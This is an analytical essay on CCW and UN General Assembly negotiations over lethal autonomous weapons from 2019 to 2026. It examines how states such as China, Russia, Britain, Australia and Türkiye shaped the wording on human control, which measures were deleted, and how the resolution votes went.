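China is now more favourable to a treaty than Russia is. Mako quotes a 2024 Chinese statement supporting a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after agreement on definitions and scope, and China said much the same in October 2025. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, China (2025) called for consensus and for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". In September 2026, it told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules for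 emerging technologies within the Convention. At the November conference, China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

China's demand that a definition come first gives it a good deal of protection. Since any party can block a definition, China can support a treaty in principle and still have a say in when conditions are right for one. The demand dates back at least to 2016, when *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* called definition and scope the "precondition" for discussing anything else.

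### Britain and Australia: control over a weapon's whole life

Britain has preferred the term "context-appropriate human involvement". Finland, which also liked the term, credited it to Britain during an expert group session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), another machine-made transcript. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", because someone who watches a screen while a weapon attacks is involved even if they can't do anything about it.

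In 2022 Britain and Australia also sponsored "principles and good practices" with Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In the text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA 2022), the sponsors ask states to consider these practices throughout a weapon's life cycle, including when they design, develop, deploy and use it. The text's stated purpose is to strengthen implementation of humanitarian law and promote responsible behaviour.

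There is a strong practical case for this approach. By the time an operator has three seconds to decide, engineers have determined what the sensors can recognise, and testers may or may not have found out whether the sensors mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle. Even an attentive operator may be unable to correct the engineers' and testers' mistakes. Several governments on the list of 42 share this view. Italy told the session that human control should begin before development, with political direction, and France wanted it throughout the life cycle.

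The danger is that states will count control at earlier stages as a substitute for control over the attack. Suppose a state scores its control from 0 to 10 at four stages, with 9 for design, 9 for testing, 6 for planning and 0 for the attack itself. Its average of 6 would satisfy a rule requiring an average of 5, although nobody can influence the attack once it begins. It would fail a rule requiring at least 5 at every stage. Sweden's statement is closer to this stricter rule. Sweden accepted measures throughout the life cycle, but named control over the use of force as a key objective.

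Australia's position on development is also a little awkward, because it counts design and testing as forms of control but told the session that the draft's references to "development" needed a case-by-case assessment. South Korea reported that the United States and India had similar reservations. These could be defended legally, since much of humanitarian law concerns how armed forces use weapons. But if design decisions count towards compliance, states have a good reason to accept obligations about design as well. Pakistan made a related point, saying that legal reviews exist to stop states from developing weapons they could never use lawfully.

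At the same session, Australia called "meaningful human control" vague and open to differing interpretations. It said the phrase did little to clarify how the law applies or guide states on complying with it, but accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a "pragmatic compromise". Australia probably made the statement on 4 March 2025, the second day of the spring session. Speakers were still discussing "control and judgment" then, and the chair had reversed the order of the two terms by May.

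Australia's stated aim was precision. A commander who asks a military lawyer whether an attack is permissible needs a more precise answer than "if your control is meaningful". Australia also wanted to move the compromise phrase out of the section on existing law, because no existing rule contains it and keeping it there could make a new policy look like an existing duty.

Still, the compromise phrase, "context-appropriate", is hardly more precise. Finland called it a "necessary caveat" wherever the text mentions human control. Sweden thought it covered both the need for meaningful human control and the need to adapt to circumstances. Stop Killer Robots preferred "meaningful", but told the session that "context-appropriate" might be meant to express the same substance. If vagueness had been Australia's only concern, it would have had reason to object to both phrases. Like the American "appropriate",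 the compromise implies no fixed minimum, which suits a government that wants flexibility.

Britain's approach to existing law is more constructive than Russia's. Britain's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed that the group write down how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. If existing law is enough, states should be able to say what it requires of a person who switches on such a weapon. A detailed enough document could help states agree on those requirements without a new treaty, although nobody could enforce it as a separate obligation.

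In 2018 Britain openly rejected negotiations on new law. Its statement to the September 2026 meeting avoided the question of legal form and asked for a mandate that would "preserve the consensus achieved last week". Wanting to preserve consensus is understandable after three years of work, but it gives the most reluctant states much influence over the next step. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Britain resisted a binding law in November and advocated a non-binding agreement, while European and NATO states supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. Britain is both a European and a NATO state, so it may have been more flexible than "resisted" suggests.

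### India and Israel: one word in the definition

India and Israel also use a smaller tactic, defending the word "lethal" in the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Varella reports that China, Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine wanted to keep the word too. Their argument is procedural, and they are correct that the expert group's mandate uses the word. Other delegations replied that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy objects.

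A government could argue, for example, that a loitering munition that homes in on radar antennas isn't a lethal weapon because its designers meant it to destroy equipment, even though the blast may kill the radar crew. The chair tried to prevent this reading by defining "lethal" as able to cause death and adding that a weapon still counts as lethal even if someone can use it without killing, so the term excludes few weapons.

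Insisting on the word "lethal" does not prove that a government opposes a treaty, and Ukraine and Japan may have different reasons from Israel for doing so. Israel, however, rejected negotiations on new law in 2018, and *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists it with Russia and the United States among the opponents of a binding treaty in November 2026.

### Closing the gaps

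Negotiators could answer each technique with more specific wording:

| Technique | Used by | Freedom it preserves | Wording that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the form to states | Russia; China, for "acceptable" weapons | To decide how much control is enough | A required result, such as the ability to stop an attack, with the method left open |
| Narrow the definition | China; India and Israel, through "lethal" | To use any weapon outside the definition | Characteristics that each suffice for a ban; "lethal" defined as a capacity |
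| Spread control over the life cycle | Britain, Australia | To have little control during the attack | A minimum at every stage |
| Declare existing law sufficient | Russia; Britain in 2013 | To avoid any new obligation | A detailed account of what existing law requires |

Only the appeal to existing law depends on there being no treaty; the other techniques would work just as well within one. If states adopted a binding protocol that used China's five conditions, or that let each party decide the form of control, they would have a treaty with almost no common requirements.

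### Sincere endorsement or cover?

A government may value human control and still oppose a treaty because it fears that rivals would sign and cheat, so its opposition does not show that it is insincere. Cases in which control requires a government to give up something it wants are better evidence of its sincerity.

One such case is a legal review that leads a state to reject or redesign a weapon because its users could not control it well enough. Mako points out that China, as a party to Additional Protocol I, must review new weapons but reveals very little about how it does so, and that other major powers are similarly secretive. There is slightly more evidence of restraint from Britain, whose forces gave up some of the Brimstone missile's autonomy in Afghanistan. But the enemy in that campaign could not jam the operators' communications, so it is weaker evidence of what Britain would do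 in a war with Russia.

Governments could also show whether they mean what they say about control by disclosing what their loitering munitions do when jamming cuts contact with the operator. A munition that then breaks off its attack is less useful to its owner, so a government that accepts this loss is probably sincere. If the munition continues, the government would have to explain how the decisions it made before contact was lost still amount to control.

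Other states can also test a government's reasons by addressing its objections. If Australia objects to vagueness, they can offer a definition and see whether it accepts. Russia faced something like this in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by the last night, the draft mandate no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". This counts against the idea that Russia only wanted freedom to choose its methods of control. It is weaker evidence about whether Russian commanders value control, because the delegation may have feared that any negotiation would end in a treaty, and its head reportedly said he had no instructions to accept one.

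Officials and officers may reveal more when they address their own side than diplomats do in Geneva. Kania compares China's five conditions with a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets. Loitering munitions easily fit that definition. The dictionary is old and defines a different term, but it suggests that the armed forces and the diplomats were describing different weapons.

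Other evidence suggests China's interest in control is real. Kania describes a military culture in which commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much independence. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied Chinese official, military and academic writing and found that its defining principles include human control led by the Communist Party and the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security.

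A government can therefore be sincere about human control and mean something different by it. A commander could keep a drone swarm under tight political control and still send it into a town without checking for civilians. To learn whether China's standard also protects civilians, one would need to see the Chinese military's training manuals and rules of engagement, particularly whether they require a commander to call off an attack that the Party wants but the law forbids.

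## The wording agreed in Geneva, 2019 to 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a text on autonomous weapons that Austria and Russia could both accept. Its term for the human role is "control and human judgment", the latest of several substitutes for "meaningful human control". The substitutes are similarly worded, and delegations argued for days over the order of the words and the place of "human". Such changes can affect whether people must control a weapon while it operates or only judge beforehand what it will do.

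| Text | Words for the human role | What "human" qualifies | Where context comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "human-machine interaction" | One side of the interaction | Among the factors that decide how much interaction is needed |
| Rolling text, March 2025 | "context-appropriate human control and judgment" | Both nouns | In the term |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Both nouns | In the term |
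| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | "control and human judgment" | "Judgment" only | In a separate paragraph |
| Final report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | "Judgment" only | Outside the term |

### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed that November. Under one of them, "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

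"Interaction" is an even weaker word than "involvement", the term Britain preferred. It covers a gunner who can only switch a weapon on and an engineer who wrote part of its code, so governments could accept the principle without giving up any weapons.

The principle on responsibility is firmer. According to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, the parties agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and force "must be retained" (Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). They agreed on substance here, but only on who is responsible for an attack, which does not settle how much control that person must have. A soldier who lays a mine, for example, is responsible for it but has no influence over whom it kills.

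By the end of 2021 the principles had not led to a treaty, an agreed definition of the weapons or a minimum level of control. The Sixth Review Conference extended the talks that December, and the expert group met for another ten days in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

The principles did leave wording that no party could easily disown. In September 2026 Britain wanted the paragraph on legal reviews brought closer to "Guiding Principle E", and the United States asked the group to copy a phrase from its own 2019 and 2023 reports. A delegation that disliked a new sentence could propose an old one that the others had already accepted. The old consensus made a new one easier to reach, but it also let reluctant states fall back on earlier wording.

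### How the rolling text worked

The chair introduced the rolling text during the expert group's second session of 2024. It combined states' proposals into draft elements of an instrument, and he revised it after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and partial revisions from September 2025. UNODA (2026) lists further versions from December 2025 and June 2026, followed by two drafts of the final report.

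The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and withdraw its support if it disliked the rest. This kept delegations discussing specific sentences for over two years, but nobody knew until the final week which sentences would stay in the text.

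The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The chair's questions to delegations in May 2025, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, most clearly show why the text says "context-appropriate". He asked whether compliance always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target. If not, did the term acknowledge that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target?

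The term thus covers both an operator who watches every strike and a commander who only sets the area and the type of target. It also sets the amount of human judgement and control at whatever is needed to comply with the law, so a government that trusts its sensors can conclude that very little is needed.

### The measures of December 2025

The measures listed under the term are more informative than the term itself. According to the December text, states should:

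- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations;
- ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission;
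- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The hypothetical loitering munition from the discussion of China's proposal shows how demanding these requirements are. It has no radio link, searches for armoured vehicles for up to six hours and destroys itself if it finds none. A commander launches it on an officer's orders, its software is fixed, and its target is a military object. Nobody can recall it, but the text accepts a self-destruct mechanism instead. The commander can also set a perimeter, even one of 100 square kilometres.

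Only the second measure could cause trouble. By the earlier rough calculation, 300 lorries with engines resembling those of armoured vehicles might enter such an area in six hours. A cautious lawyer would say that the commander cannot adequately anticipate what the munition will hit, while a less cautious one could reply that the commander knew the traffic and considered the risk acceptable. Which of them is right depends on the meaning of "adequately", a word no more precise than "meaningful".

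A limit on the number of engagements addresses a different risk from limits on area and time. Suppose one in fifty of a system's strikes hits the wrong object. A system allowed 4 strikes will make 0.08 mistakes on average, and one allowed 200 will make 4, even if both operate in the same area for the same hour.

The verbs in the text are weak. It says that judgement and control are "needed" and that states "should" ensure them through measures listed "inter alia", so the list is neither compulsory nor complete. The text also lacked two things that campaigners wanted. Article 36 (2025) had complained that an early version did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects, and did not deal properly with weapons that target people.

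By July 2026 the draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December version had not, but it no longer included the limit on targets. The ICRC, which wanted autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, objected that the loss of this limit and the lack of a ban on targeting people "significantly undermine" the draft.

### Monday to Wednesday: the requests

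The chair opened the last session on Monday 31 August by telling delegations that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours. He refused to hold a general exchange of views because positions were already well known, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, which is machine-made like those of the other sessions. Delegations had the July draft and a set of suggestions that he had circulated on 11 August to explore compromises.

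Tuesday's main subject was the human role. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered that day, welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations. States concentrated on four paragraphs of the chair's suggestions. The first, third and fourth covered the applicable law, context and measures, respectively. The second required "control and human judgment". People could exercise control "directly or indirectly" and had to determine, from the anticipated effects, that the use of a weapon would comply with the law.

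Delegations disagreed about what should happen after that determination. One proposed edit, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Singapore replied that this implied constant human control and contradicted the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives in seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC and New Zealand worried that compliance might stop at the determination and not extend to the action that followed.

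Singapore's example is convincing for a missile-defence gun, which finishes its task almost at once. It is less convincing for a munition that searches for six hours, because a school may let out or a convoy of refugees may arrive in that time. The proposed edit could have distinguished between the two by requiring the capacity to intervene only where there is time to use it.

On Wednesday the chair turned to the rest of the text, and Russia asked for several deletions. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning session, Russia called the paragraph on investigating incidents an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. It saw no need for the closing paragraph, under which states would take the elements into account in design, development and use. It also said that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant, and that accepting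 these terms without definitions would be problematic.

Pakistan gave the best defence of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. People can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and they can rely on that judgement only if the weapon consistently behaves as predicted. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was accountable. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between control and accountability.

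The United States told the same meeting that it could not accept several paragraphs as drafted, saying they misstated the law or exceeded the group's mandate. It opposed a separate prohibition, which the ICRC considered essential, on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also said that autonomous weapons are not persons, so civilians cannot be the object of an attack "by" them, and it preferred "by means of". Supporters of human control had good reason to welcome that correction, because it treats the weapon as a tool and the attack as something people do.

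Other governments sought a compromise. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of Wednesday afternoon, Australia proposed adding "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable". Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable" and suggested dropping "traceable", because engineers use the word to mean reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, which is close to explaining its outputs. Ukraine, which is at war, supported requiring predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants a weapon that behaves as expected.

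### Thursday and Friday: the deletions

On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised draft that omitted a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that the duty might return in future negotiations.

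The revised draft kept the references to predictability and reliability and added explanations of them. The December text had asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft asked states to ensure that these things "can be understood". A state could meet this requirement by providing a clear manual, even if nobody read it. The new wording only partly closed the gap that Article 36 had complained about.

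Many delegations were ready to stop revising the draft. South Korea said that the group had reached its destination, and Canada accepted the text as it stood. Portugal and France reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the entire package.

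The chair sent the four paragraphs on the law and the human role to informal talks that evening. Many delegations treated them as a package, since what a state could accept in one depended on the wording of the others. Canada, for instance, had preferred "human judgment and control" but would accept the reverse order if the paragraph still left people to decide how much control was necessary. Closed talks make such exchanges easier but leave no public record of what each state conceded.

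The group did not meet formally on Friday morning. In the afternoon the chair put the definition on the screen, read out his understanding of it and heard a statement from Türkiye. He then suspended the meeting until 7.30 in the evening and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is the 4th. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced on Saturday, before the text was public, that 128 countries had agreed.

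Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Two of these deletions closely match requests Russia made on Wednesday, but other governments may have supported them in the closed talks.

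A week later, Austria complained of last-minute changes by a few delegations. It was right about the timing, since the requirement of predictability was still in the draft on Thursday. But the objections were not new. Russia and the United States had both said on Wednesday that they were repeating earlier concerns, and the reservation at the head of the rolling text had always allowed them to withhold agreement until the end.

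The outcome also shows that states opposed to a treaty had more bargaining power, because they could accept either an imperfect report or none. States that wanted a treaty needed a text to build on, so they preferred an imperfect report to none. Switzerland had warned against further deletions on Thursday, but it joined the consensus after the group had made them.

### What the new order of words changes

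When the chair presented the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United Nations transcript renders the first mention as "controlling human judgment", but he repeated the phrase in its usual form in the same sentence.

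The order of the nouns matters less than the position of "human". The chair had already switched the nouns once, between March and May 2025, but "human" came before both nouns in each version. In the adopted phrase, "human" modifies only "judgment". Portugal insisted on Tuesday that control must be inherently human. Britain disagreed, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state needs and that the critical thing is to maintain human judgement in applying the law. Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that somebody must control the system continuously.

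A geofence, software that stops a drone from leaving a set area, illustrates the difference. If a commander draws the fence around empty desert, the case fits both versions of the phrase, because the software limits the weapon and a person has judged where it may go. If a battle-management program draws the fence and a commander approves the mission as a whole, a critic could object under the older wording that nobody exercised human control over the area. Under the new wording, a government could answer that the fence is the control and the approval is the human judgement.

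How much this matters depends on the rest of the paragraph. In the August version, the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control, so Greece could accept the new phrase although it preferred the old one. The chair said that the final report also specifies how people exercise control and judgement. A government that wanted to count software as control would therefore have to explain away more of the text than two words.

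With "context-appropriate" removed, a permissive government can no longer cite the adjective to argue that the context made very little control appropriate. But the phrase now has no adjective, so it is open to Article 36's objection of 2013, that every weapon is under human control in some minimal sense. "Meaningful" and "context-appropriate" were both attempts to indicate how much control is enough, and the term on which the group reached consensus gives no such indication.

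Something similar happened to the reference to the law. Earlier versions referred to international law, "in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch complains that the final text covers only IHL. But Britain said on Tuesday that American wording modelled on the Convention's preamble would cover all relevant legal obligations, and the chair adopted the preamble's language two days later. Bangladesh had wanted the text to also cover human rights law and the law on the use of force. It can still argue that some of those rules apply in armed conflict, while Israel, which wanted a reference to IHL alone, can argue that the preamble's language means only IHL.

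### Türkiye's interpretive statement

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye made an interpretive statement, putting on record how it read the text. Such a statement lets a government join a consensus without accepting other governments' understanding of the words. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, had intended to speak after the adoption but could not, so it spoke on Friday afternoon instead. It asked for the statement to appear in the record and on the Convention's website.

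According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and as not requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It took each "must" in the text to reflect existing obligations, which apply to a state only as far as it has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it denied that joining the consensus meant recognising these rules as customary law. It also repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

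On two of these points, Türkiye was closer to the ICRC than the tone of its statement suggests. The ICRC had told the group on Tuesday that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, and that the requirement to control a weapon's effects follows from existing law and is not a new standard. Both therefore hold that the words only restate existing law, but they have different law in mind. The ICRC includes a duty to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of every attack, while Türkiye means the law that binds Türkiye.

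Britain explained on Tuesday that the judgements in question come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. A state outside the Protocol, such as Turkey, still has customary duties to take precautions, but it can dispute their details. If a Turkish commander and a British one used the same munition in the same way, their governments might apply different rules and both claim to have followed the text.

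Türkiye also said that the measure against unsupervised changes does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". Few people would object to autonomous navigation, but "including" introduces examples, and a commander can also authorise autonomous target selection in advance. If the parameters are "armoured vehicles in this province until midnight", the weapon could choose which vehicles to attack, and when, without changing the parameters.

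Türkiye's interpretive statement does not change what the text means for other states. Other delegations heard it and adopted the report that night, but this does not mean that they accepted Türkiye's reading. The statement will mainly be useful later, when somebody cites the report as evidence that states have recognised a duty of human control. Türkiye can then cite the record and say that it never recognised one. The statement is unusually candid, and it shows outsiders what Türkiye agreed to more clearly than the agreed text does.

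### The definition in paragraph 25

The group had more success describing the weapons. By November 2024 it had provisionally agreed on a characterisation that began with an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The wording had changed to "functionally integrated" by December 2025, and in September 2026 the components were described as "operating together". To fit the characterisation, a system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without its operator intervening.

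Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, calls the formula a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). His example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it and fell outside the definition under the older wording. Sari argues that a much looser combination may qualify under the new wording. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari considers this open to question.

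Modern armed forces increasingly connect sensors, software and weapons in networks. A drone may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it, and the closest gun may fire. For the next target, all three may be different. Sari points out that it is then not necessarily possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon system. Because the definition depends on capability, read literally it may also cover sensors that are merely able to supply data for such an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I might have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it and expects the question to return in future negotiations.

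The chair tried to settle two other questions by reading his understanding into the record. He said that only a weapon's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function. A munition designed to destroy radars therefore counts if its blast can kill the crew. His statement is clearer than the text, in which a reader might take "results in loss of life" to describe what the weapon does rather than what it could do.

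His other clarification was about an exclusion for weapons that engage a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, which closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. The chair said that personnel must have chosen the group themselves, such as a particular formation, and that a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection does not qualify. The definition would therefore exclude a swarm sent against a formation of tanks but cover one sent against tanks in general.

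But the clarification does not resolve Tan's case of the tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives. The personnel determined the group at launch, but it is no longer a formation when the drones find its members. In the debate on this paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation opposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement because the essential question was who determines the target. On that view, the swarm stays outside the definition as long as it attacks only those tanks, wherever they go. This leaves open whether the swarm can tell them from other tanks of the same model.

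### Which measures survived

The public debate, the chair's presentation and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions show fairly well what happened to the December 2025 measures.

| Measure in December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legality | Apparently kept, but without the reference to ethical considerations |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control | Kept in part: people must judge the anticipated effects, which must be capable of being understood |
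| Limits on types of targets, duration and area | Apparently kept, without figures |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the August suggestions and apparently not restored |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | Kept, with "material" as the threshold |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Apparently kept |
| Use only against military objects | Gone by July 2026 |

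The entries marked "apparently" rest partly on the absence of these measures from Human Rights Watch's list of losses. The evidence suggests that the number of engagements was lost, because Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked on Tuesday for its return, and the chair did not mention restoring it when he explained Thursday's draft.

The wording that survived goes further than the guiding principles of 2019. A weapon that learns to attack a new type of target during a mission, without anyone's approval, would be hard to reconcile with the adopted text, whereas the phrase "human-machine interaction" would not have excluded it. States have also agreed that a person must consider the likely effects of an attack before the weapon is used. These points of agreement are modest, and most armed forces would probably say that they already follow both.

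Some of the deletions matter more than others. A commander who must judge a weapon's effects in advance needs a predictable and reliable weapon, so the text still implies predictability and reliability. It does not imply traceability or explainability in the same way. If a munition mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle and destroys it, an investigator will want to know which sensor readings led to the mistake. A state that has kept no such data can still claim that its commander judged properly beforehand, and the investigator will have little evidence to test that claim.

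The parties did not agree on legal form. Human Rights Watch noted that Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 of the 128 parties in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. But the expert group described the contents of its report as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the Review Conference in November failed to agree on a specific mandate for a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

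The status of even the surviving measures is disputed. The ICRC told the group that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary, and that nobody should present them as optional. Canada, which spoke next, said that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. If a state used a munition that nobody could deactivate and that had no self-destruct mechanism, but confined it to a small area of empty sea, it would have omitted something essential by the ICRC's account, though by Canada's it may have chosen the measures that suited the circumstances.

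## The votes in New York and the November 2026 mandate

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons show how governments vote when none of them has a veto. Member states vote on each draft twice. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approves it in the autumn, and the plenary usually adopts it in December.

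### Four years of resolutions

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | States against in the plenary (for 2026, in the committee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
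| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Usually in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2023 members cast twelve fewer votes in favour in the plenary than in the committee, but opposition had not grown. The UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), shows that 26 members did not vote in the plenary, which was held three days before Christmas. Niger, which had voted against in the committee, abstained.

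The Assembly's requests grew stronger while the majority accepting them stayed roughly the same size. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it called informal talks in New York for the following year, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 draft calls on them to move on to negotiating one, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

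The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. The new reference to negotiations may partly explain the shift, but the administration had also changed. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that, on the day of the 2025 vote, the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI that only convened informal exchanges. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained when the Assembly called the New York talks, after voting in favour a year earlier. Of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

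The resolutions are much vaguer about the human role than the texts from Geneva. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked for views on "the role of humans in the use of force", and it repeated the phrase in 2024. In its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it stressed the importance of this role for responsibility, accountability and compliance with international law. That resolution does not mention human control, and "role" commits a government to even less than the British term "involvement".

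On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems that include AI. Britain and France voted against it, although neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked for less and received 46 more votes. That gap does not measure how unpopular human control is, because nuclear-armed states may have objected to the nuclear resolution for other reasons.

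According to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Russia objected in 2023 that the Assembly was trying to undermine the expert group in Geneva and was ignoring the useful role of autonomous weapons in defence. Russia still voted against the 2025 resolution, although the text partly met both objections. The resolution praised the expert group's rolling text, addressed its main request to the CCW's parties and acknowledged that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

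### Counting the states that are ready to negotiate

In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) reports that Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November. Another 26 states declared their support at the group's March 2026 session, and four more at its last session, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. The later figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots.

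The monitors count every state that has ever declared its support, so the total can rise even if some governments lose interest. For instance, Brazil submitted a working paper in November 2025 on behalf of 44 states. Four of those were new, so two of the original 42 must have been missing, but both stayed in the count. The monitors also accept group statements, such as one by the African Group in March, so a government can be on the list without having made its own statement.

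The 76 states may not all support a treaty or the latest version of the text. Their joint statements refer to negotiating "an instrument", which need not be a treaty, and Automated Decision Research notes that some of the states have not explicitly backed a legal instrument. The states were also responding to versions of the text from May 2025 to 31 August 2026. The expert group made its last deletions after that, and a government that liked the predictability requirement may be less enthusiastic about a text without it.

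The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted halfway through the Review Conference are a different group. The coalition was tracking positions on a legally binding instrument, regardless of the text it might be based on. Jurist notes that the total includes states merely open to negotiating one, so a government that would not block treaty talks counts the same as Austria. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument.

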